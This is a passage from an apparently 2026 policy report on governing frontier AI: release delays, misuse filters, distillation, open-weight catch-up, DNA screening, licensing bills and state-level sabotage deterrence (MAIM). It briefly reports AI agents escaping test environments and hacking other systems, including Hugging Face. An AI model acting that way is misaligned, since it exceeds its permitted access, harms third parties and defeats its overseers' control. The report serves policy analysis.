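The suspension also gave other countries a reason to worry about depending on an American service. US organisations in Glasswing were the first to get Mythos 5 back. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), which gives organisations in other countries, such as hospitals, little reassurance.

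On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. He wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic had also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. At the same time as the release pause, Amodei announced a separate six-week delay in training the company's next model.

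Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies should slow down enough to develop the technology safely, but that a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable. Some people in the industry would go further. Six days before his announcement, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

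Restricting a model to internal use would prevent customers from misusing or copying it. It would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. It would also increase the company's advantage over everyone else, which worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. Defenders would lose access too, unless the company kept lending them the model.

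### Stolen keys and copied answers

Software connects to an AI service with a key, a long password that identifies the customer's account. In one case Anthropic described in September, criminals stole a company's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The real customer could have passed any identity check, so only monitoring could expose the thieves. A vetted defender's key would be worth much more to a criminal, because the account would have fewer filters. That is a good reason for Glasswing's requirement that partners meet security standards before they get access.

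A competitor can copy some of a model's ability without stealing anything from the server. In a method called distillation, it sends the model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic attributed 151 million queries over three months to Alibaba, or about 1.7 million a day. Spread across 10,000 accounts, that would be only 170 a day per account, which a busy programmer's software could easily send. Fable 5's filters look for signs of copying and send suspicious requests to a weaker model.

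A model trained to copy another can learn only from the answers it receives, so filters on hacking and biology should keep the most dangerous material out of the copy. But general skill at programming or reasoning still carries over, and whoever makes the copy can release it without any safeguards.

### A lead of about three months

Open-weight developers also catch up through their own research. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

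Mozilla based its estimate of about four months on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In the same data, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Short trends like these often change, though, and the comparison leaves out the stronger models that companies have not released.

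General test scores may also be a poor guide to dangerous abilities, so the Mythos case is more informative. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates the release of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to August. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic said GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. By that account, Zhipu had come close in this one skill in less than three months. Anthropic is a competitor, so independent tests would be better evidence.

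An open-weight developer can try to leave dangerous abilities out of its model. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the data it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous version had scored only 33%, so the removal took away about a sixth of the improvement. The effect was probably small because much of hacking is ordinary programming, which Moonshot's customers want the model to do well.

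The difference could matter more in a long attack. If an attack had ten independent steps, each as hard as a typical task in the test, the chance of completing all ten would fall from 37% to 12%. But an attacker can usually retry a failed step. Since the weights are public, a skilled user could also train the model on the missing material.

### What a delay is worth

After GLM-5.3 came out, Fable 5's filters could no longer stop a determined criminal from getting nearly Mythos-level skill at exploiting flaws. Whether the earlier delay was worthwhile depends mostly on what defenders had fixed by then.

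Anthropic estimated in May that Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 genuine, serious flaws in open-source software. The table shows how many would remain unpatched at different hypothetical repair speeds.

| Flaws patched each month | Left after 4 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,700 | 3,300 |
| 300 | 2,700 | 300 |
| 1,000 | None | None |

The first row is roughly the pace of Glasswing's early weeks, which would leave most of the flaws in place even after a year's delay. Patching 300 a month would fix twice as many flaws in four months as the slow pace would in a year. Money and staff for repairs can therefore matter more than a longer delay. The table assumes that nobody finds more flaws and that every user installs the fixes, so the real result would be worse.

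A delay has some value even if defenders waste it. In the simple model of misuse with one successful attack a year, a four-month delay would prevent a third of an attack on average. After that, the risk would be as high as it would have been without the delay. The lasting benefit comes from fixing flaws, but in Mosk's study early access did not reduce the number of flaws that attackers exploited.

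Four months would help much less against an engineered virus. Installing air filters and building vaccine factories takes years, so those defences would be ready in time only if closed models stayed years ahead of open ones, which no company can count on. Amodei says that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back. If open models are only about three months behind, a developer that keeps every new model to itself for much longer than that could end up selling models no better than the ones people can download free.

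### Screening DNA orders

Controls on physical supplies keep working after a model's weights are public. Many genetic engineering projects need custom-made DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. A careful supplier compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks that the customer is a genuine laboratory.

These checks are currently far from reliable. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers had disguised the order, as a terrorist would. Amodei supports making screening compulsory in addition to safeguards on AI.

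AI can also make screening harder. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening software often missed them. They warned the software's makers before publishing, and the updated versions caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The researchers tested this only on computers and made none of the toxins.

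Screening also misses DNA that some laboratories make on their own machines, and each supplier sees only the orders it receives. But a false alarm usually does less harm to an honest customer than a blocked AI request does, because a supplier can telephone the laboratory and ask what the DNA is for, while an AI service has to decide within seconds. Hackers don't need to order anything comparable to DNA, so there is no similar place to stop them once they have a capable open-weight model.

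## Licensing and other legal controls

Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back, but another company could choose differently. A law would bind every developer in its jurisdiction. The strictest kind is a licensing law, which forbids an activity until an authority permits it. An AI licence could cover building a model, releasing it or using it, and each has a precedent in another industry.

### Reactors, medicines and explosives

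| Licence to | Existing example | What officials can count | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Nuclear power plants | Reactors and fuel | Large groups of AI chips |
| Release | Medicines | Products and factories | Versions of a model |
| Use | Explosives | Amounts bought and stored | User accounts |

A US company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both to build a nuclear plant and to run it. The commission keeps inspectors at each plant and can order it to shut down. These rules are easier to enforce because a reactor takes years to build and is almost impossible to hide.

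Medicines are easier to make in secret, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concentrates on trials and sales. In 1960 and 1961 one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for better evidence about the sedative thalidomide and never approved it. She could block its sale because she had the power to refuse approval; without that power, she could only have reported her concerns. In countries that allowed thalidomide, it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies.

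Buyers of explosives in the US generally need a federal licence or permit, which roughly 10,000 people and businesses hold. Officials check their backgrounds and inspect the places where they store explosives.

Officials could require a licence for AI models whose training uses more than a set amount of computing. EU law presumes that a model poses special risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today, an equally capable model would take only 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss the later model, while lowering the threshold to keep up would require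 more and more small developers to get licences.

Regulators who require a licence to release an AI system have to deal with copying. In the early 1990s the US required a licence to export strong encryption software, but the program PGP spread abroad anyway. Its supporters later printed the code as a book, exported the book legally and scanned it in Europe. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

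Licensing every user would be impractical, since ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion users a week. Licensing access to only the most dangerous abilities might be feasible. If one ChatGPT user in 10,000 needed unrestricted help with virology or hacking, that would mean 120,000 licences, about 12 times the number for explosives. AI companies already vet some of these users, and a law could let a public authority decide who gets access instead.

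### From licences to capability limits

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of ability and revoke the licences of companies that broke the rules. Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict how developers used their models. Projects below a high threshold would not need licences or audits. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their own outline for a licensing body that September, but Congress did not enact it.

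The 2023 post also suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast AI's abilities grew each year. Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November 2026 would limit how far AI's abilities exceed people's. Constantin reports that a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

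Their suggested measure, perplexity, is easy to calculate. If a model gives the correct next tokens in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score. But perplexity is a poor way to compare AI with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small language model, though nobody would have called that model superhuman in the strong sense. Perplexity also averages over all the text in the test, so a developer could remove virology from a model's training and hardly change its score. Perplexity may show how fast AI is improving, but officials would still need separate tests for dangerous abilities.

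Constantin notes that the proposal, besides leaving the first limit open, does not say who would check that companies complied or what would happen to one that didn't. Without outside checks, each company would judge its own safeguards, and one that broke the agreement could gain a lead over those that kept it if there were no penalty. The proposal is meant to prevent this, since OpenAI says shared rules are needed so that careful companies don't fall behind.

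OpenAI wants legislation as well as an agreement. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its head of global affairs asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessments and incident reports, and urged it to act before it adjourned.

### Disclosure is not permission

Most of the laws in force or about to take effect require developers to explain how they manage risks. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the California and New York laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois audits.

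| Law | Main duties | Approval needed before release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
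| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | No, but officials can restrict a model |
| China's rules on generative AI, since 2023 | Pass a security assessment and file with the authorities | In practice yes, for many public services |

Under SB 53, California can punish a developer for breaking its own published framework or lying about it, but not for having a weak one. If a framework allows the release of a model that gives novices some help with weapons, the developer wouldn't violate SB 53 by releasing it. A stronger bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

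Disclosure is still useful because outsiders can compare companies' promises, and an auditor may find that a company isn't keeping them. Lehane says that OpenAI supported all three state laws and hopes that other states will copy them until Congress turns them into a national standard. But the fines are small for the largest companies. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation is 0.005% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion.

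The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also test models and restrict their sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). These powers usually apply after a release, so they resemble a product recall more than a licence. On 4 December Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption protects such tests.

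China comes closest to requiring permission. Before offering the public a chatbot able to influence opinion, a company must assess its security and file with the internet regulator. A technical standard calls for testing the model on at least 500 questions it should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. A model could answer 25 of the 500 and still pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for political content, the standard's main focus, but not for instructions on making a weapon. The rules also exempt services not open to the public in mainland China.

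### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, the US had no federal licensing law, despite several attempts at one. In September, senators were drafting a bill that would have let the government block unsafe models and let developers challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. By the end of the month, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

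The House was not much faster. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger bills that were under consideration by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

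| Bill | Who would test models | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Government safety standards |

Of the three bills, only the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a full licensing system. The SAFE AI Act would go further in other ways, letting officials limit how fast a company's models improve and making developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It is also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

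Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is delay, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. That is about six times as long as closed models' current lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Congress does not pass the three bills before its present term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to start again in the next Congress.

Other proposals would give the government less power than licensing would. One bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Such an order could stop an AI agent's attack on a power company, but only after the attack had begun. Amodei has suggested a law based on risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working within companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control of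 the overall pace of AI development. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his ideas were received without enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

The White House has so far preferred agreements. In September, six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord created no binding rules. A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

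Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases. The government forced Fable 5 offline in June without a licensing law. A statute could at least set out in advance what developers had to prove and give them a way to appeal.

### Protection for incumbents

Licences can protect established companies from competition. If testing, paperwork and delays cost $20 million per model, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. Large companies may therefore welcome a rule that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

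Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it down, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. His objection is stronger against rules that the companies write and enforce themselves than against a public regulator, though the regulator would need staff who understood the models as well as the companies do.

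The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Lehane wants the rules to cover only the handful of rich companies at the frontier, and says they should not become "open-weights policy by another name". Regulators could also waive fees for small companies. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug, but can waive the fee for a small company's first application. These measures would protect most start-ups, but they would not help a new company that was about to catch up with the leaders, because the rules would start to apply to it just as it became a serious competitor.

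Lehane also argues that public standards would make power less concentrated, because the leading companies now set their own rules. Whether they would depends on who grants the licences. A government could refuse a licence to a company whose owner had criticised it, or exempt its own army. Licensing could therefore increase the danger of an AI-enabled coup unless courts could overrule the regulator.

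### Agreements between competitors

US competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Karpf had noted the day before that Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Similar statements do not prove an agreement, but they may make companies nervous about discussing one.

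Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court said it was for Congress to decide whether competition was harmful. A court could reject a private pact to limit AI's abilities for the same reason. The proposal itself is in some tension with the case for competition, since OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* praises competition for driving progress and preventing concentrated power.

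Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A licensing law avoids most of this antitrust problem, because competitors are allowed to lobby together for a law and obeying it is not a conspiracy. The lawsuit is therefore a better argument against the companies' voluntary limits than against legal ones, and it gives companies that sincerely want to slow down a reason to prefer legislation.

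### Published weights and foreign developers

Since nobody can recall published weights, a licensing law would have to stop the next model before its release. It could also ban companies from hosting or selling a dangerous open model, but that would mainly inconvenience ordinary customers.

A country can also apply its rules to foreign companies that want to sell there, as the EU does. This gives the EU some power over a Chinese company with European customers, but much less over a developer that gives away its model weights and has no staff, office or revenue in Europe.

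In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open weights. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule.

The length of the review is the hardest part of licensing to get right. If a review took six months and foreign open-weight models were three months behind, people could download an unlicensed equivalent halfway through the review. American defenders would still be waiting for the licensed model, unless the law let them use it early. A review of a few weeks would avoid this, but it might be too short to find a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for.

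Some legal controls depend less on where the AI was made. In September California's legislature sent the governor AB 1864, a bill that would require suppliers of custom DNA and manufacturers of DNA-making machines to follow federal screening standards. Hacking requires no similar purchase that could be screened, so a national licence can do little about hackers who use foreign models unless other governments adopt similar rules.

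## Deterrence and nonproliferation between states

A national law can't stop a foreign government from building superhuman AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI proposed that states stop one another from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks.

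"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a strategy with three parts. Powerful states would deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. They would also practise nonproliferation by keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. And each would try to stay competitive, for example by adopting AI weapons and making advanced chips at home instead of depending on Taiwan.

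Hendrycks and his co-authors named the first part Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side dared to launch nuclear weapons because the other could still retaliate.

### From detection to sabotage

A state first has to find out what its rival is doing. The main warning sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems do AI research without people. A small lead could then grow into an overwhelming one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a capable state could find and damage such a project, because most AI companies have weak security and the largest data centres produce too much heat to put underground easily.

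Next, the state tells its rival what it won't tolerate and what it will do in response. The response might begin with covert interference in a model's training, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down.

The rival should hold back because it expects to lose the project before finishing it. It could try to protect its data centres, but that would take money and time away from research. MAIM does not depend on retaliation, since the state acts before the rival has superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

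### When the threat is credible

Suppose, for illustration, that letting a rival finish brings a 30% chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 30. Sabotage brings a certain loss of 5 and a 10% chance of a war in which the state loses another 100, an expected loss of 15 in total. The state would lose less by attacking, so its threat is credible. If the chance of war is 40%, the expected loss from sabotage rises to 45 and the rival can ignore the threat. The threat stops being credible when the chance of war reaches 25%.

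That assumes sabotage always works. More generally, it makes sense if

c + wW < s × pL

where c is the cost of sabotage, w is the chance of war, W is the cost of war, s is the chance that sabotage stops the project, and pL is the expected loss if the rival finishes. If sabotage works only half the time, the right-hand side falls from 30 to 15, and the state gains nothing by attacking even when the chance of war is 10%.

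A state's threat to sabotage a rival's AI project can fail to deter the rival even if it is credible, meaning the state would do better to attack than to wait. Suppose sabotage works 80% of the time and a successful project is worth 100 to the rival. Racing then has an expected gain of 20. Subtracting 5 for wasted investment and 10 for a 10% chance of a war with losses of 100 leaves a gain of 5, so the rival races.

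Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a similar objection in 2025, that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats of sabotage would still help by making a rival spend money on protection and choose less alarming methods. They add that if the rival refused all negotiation, other states would have better grounds for stronger action. This is a weaker claim than saying MAIM would prevent superintelligence.

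### Where to draw the line

AI research can be automated gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a country could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an ambiguous red line can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the US power grid. States could also clarify their limits through regular talks, or through mild sabotage that serves as a warning.

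However, the cyberattack example also counts against MAIM, because under MAIM the saboteur is the one launching the cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar American nuclear threat from 2018 as a reason China might not dare to attack US data centres.

Companies in both countries may also intend to cross the proposed line. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier developers plan for AI that improves AI. The blogger jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". A government that threatened foreign projects for doing this would have to restrain its own companies too.

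### Hidden projects and sudden progress

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether states could see enough of a rival's AI work for deterrence to succeed. Satellite photos of a data centre won't show whether its computers are serving customers or designing the next model. Wildeford and Delaney add that a project might spread its work across many sites or move underground.

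Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks suggests that an AI system could examine a rival's secret code and tell inspectors only whether the rival had complied.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that this plan is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to get the inspections. The paper proposes drawing the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. States could monitor that more easily, but they would have to give up some benefits of advanced AI for longer.

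Critics also disagree about how fast a recursion, in which AI repeatedly improves AI, would happen. MIRI thinks it might be over before anyone could respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects a long series of small advances that arrive in some fields well before others, and no single moment when one country could dominate the rest.

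These objections can't all be right, but each would weaken MAIM. MAIM works best when AI progress is neither very fast nor slow, because a state may not notice very fast progress in time and may see no reason to risk a war over slow progress.

### Whether sabotage would work

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubt that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. MIRI thinks sabotage would usually only delay a project, because developers can return to a saved copy of a model and use other computers. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

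Iran has since become a less encouraging example for supporters of MAIM. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it negotiate an end to its programme have not yet succeeded. Unlike Iran, both leading AI powers could threaten nuclear retaliation.

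Better defences against covert sabotage could make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if such sabotage stopped working, MAIM would depend on threats of missile attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other obsessively and could easily misread what it saw.

Hendrycks and Khoja say the danger comes from the race itself. A state such as Russia, with a weak AI industry, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's models. An agreed series of smaller steps could make that less likely, but only if the other side recognised a limited attack as limited.

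*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to show why nuclear deterrence may not carry over to AI. In the model, a nuclear power gains by striking first only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. If I is 5 and D is 100, the prize must be worth 950 when π is 10%, but only about 17 when π is 90%. A country that loses the AI race could not retaliate at all, according to the model, so the leader has no such reason for restraint.

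That conclusion depends on superintelligence giving its owner complete dominance. If nuclear weapons remained usable, as Fearon expects, the loser could still retaliate. It would also have less reason to attack early, which would weaken the case for MAIM.

### How likely MAIM is

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true:

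- China expects to be almost powerless if the United States alone has superintelligence (about 70%).
- China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these three estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as predicted. The estimates are one person's judgements, and the result changes a lot with them. Three estimates of 80% would give 51%, and three of 50% would give 12.5%.

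Recent evidence on the first claim is mixed. jacquesthibs reports that *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November 2026 that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But his impression is that Chinese AI companies take human-level AI more seriously than superintelligence. Some Chinese readers may also see the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Delaney adds that China might expect to catch up or steal the model, which would give it less reason to attack.

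### Resilience and restraint

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep watching the other, avoid falling far behind and prepare its society for attacks and accidents involving AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down.

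Some of this conflicts with MAIM. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden data centres so that nobody could destroy them in a first strike, but MAIM requires them to stay visible and vulnerable. His approach is safer if progress is gradual, but if one country could leap ahead in months, hidden data centres would make its rivals more afraid.

Other proposals rely on self-interest. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require trust. Each side would still need enough evidence that the other was holding back.

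On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's published account of the meeting adds little detail.

### People whom threats don't reach

Deterrence of this kind hardly affects someone who wants to use an existing model to make a weapon. That person has no large data centre to sabotage, and the police may not know who they are until after an attack. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act even if they expected to die. Hendrycks therefore accepts that states can't reliably deter such people, and relies on nonproliferation to stop them from getting dangerous AI.

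A government could instead threaten the supplier, for example with sanctions against a country whose companies publish a dangerous model. But the threat would have to work before the model was published, and governments would have to agree on which models were dangerous.

### Tracking chips and guarding weights

To stop terrorists and rogue states from acquiring large amounts of computing power, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* recommends recording who owns advanced chips, inspecting data centres and enforcing export controls more strictly. Tamper-evident cameras could watch data centres around the clock, and officials could verify that owners had destroyed obsolete chips.

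Signal timing could also help verify where chips are. If a chip answers a signal from a trusted server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because the signal can't travel faster than light. This could reveal chips shipped to the wrong continent, but not what people do with chips that stay in the right place.

Tracking chips works better for preventing a group from training a new frontier model than for preventing it from using an existing one, because training takes many chips and running a copy for the group's own use takes far fewer.

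The second measure is to protect a model's weights from theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Hendrycks would concentrate on stopping terrorists and disloyal employees, because keeping out a superpower's spies is far harder and matters less. That priority suits MAIM, which depends on superpowers being able to see into one another's projects. Delaney similarly suggests that supporters of MAIM should not seek the highest level of cybersecurity.

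Widespread access to superhuman hacking AI would narrow the gap in hacking ability between terrorists and superpowers. Security that only a national intelligence agency can break today might not keep out a small group with such an AI. A government that stole a model could also lose its copy to someone else.

Guarding a model's weights doesn't help once its developer publishes them, and neither do safeguards on AI companies' services. The best open model is only about three months behind the closed ones. Stopping dangerous models from spreading would therefore require the United States and China to agree on what their companies may publish, as well as on where chips may go.

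### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear nonproliferation depends heavily on controlling fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium). AI chips resemble fissile material in some ways, but model weights do not.

| | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Large specialised plants | A few very advanced factories | Costly training, then almost free copies |
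| Amount needed | Several kilograms for a bomb | Many to train a frontier model, fewer to run one | One copy |
| Ordinary users | Reactors and laboratories | Companies everywhere | Potentially almost anyone |
| After a theft | The owner may notice that it is missing | The owner may notice that they are missing | The owner still has the original |

The comparison between nuclear and AI nonproliferation holds best for the interests that powerful states share. The United States benefits when Russia keeps track of all its own plutonium, and rival governments could benefit when each keeps track of its own advanced chips. They could cooperate on this without being friends or limiting their own AI.

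The analogy between AI chips and fissile material breaks down because better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given AI capability, whereas better software doesn't let a bomb-maker do without fissile material. Chips also have so many ordinary uses that strict controls would affect far more businesses than controls on plutonium do.

Even nuclear agreements need continuing political support. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026, and that year's conference to review the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty ended without consensus. Perry World House still sees opportunities for new agreements on the use of AI with nuclear weapons, perhaps more than in other areas of AI or nuclear policy.

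Governments would have less time to negotiate about AI than they had with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, but according to Anthropic, the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos at exploiting software flaws in about six months.
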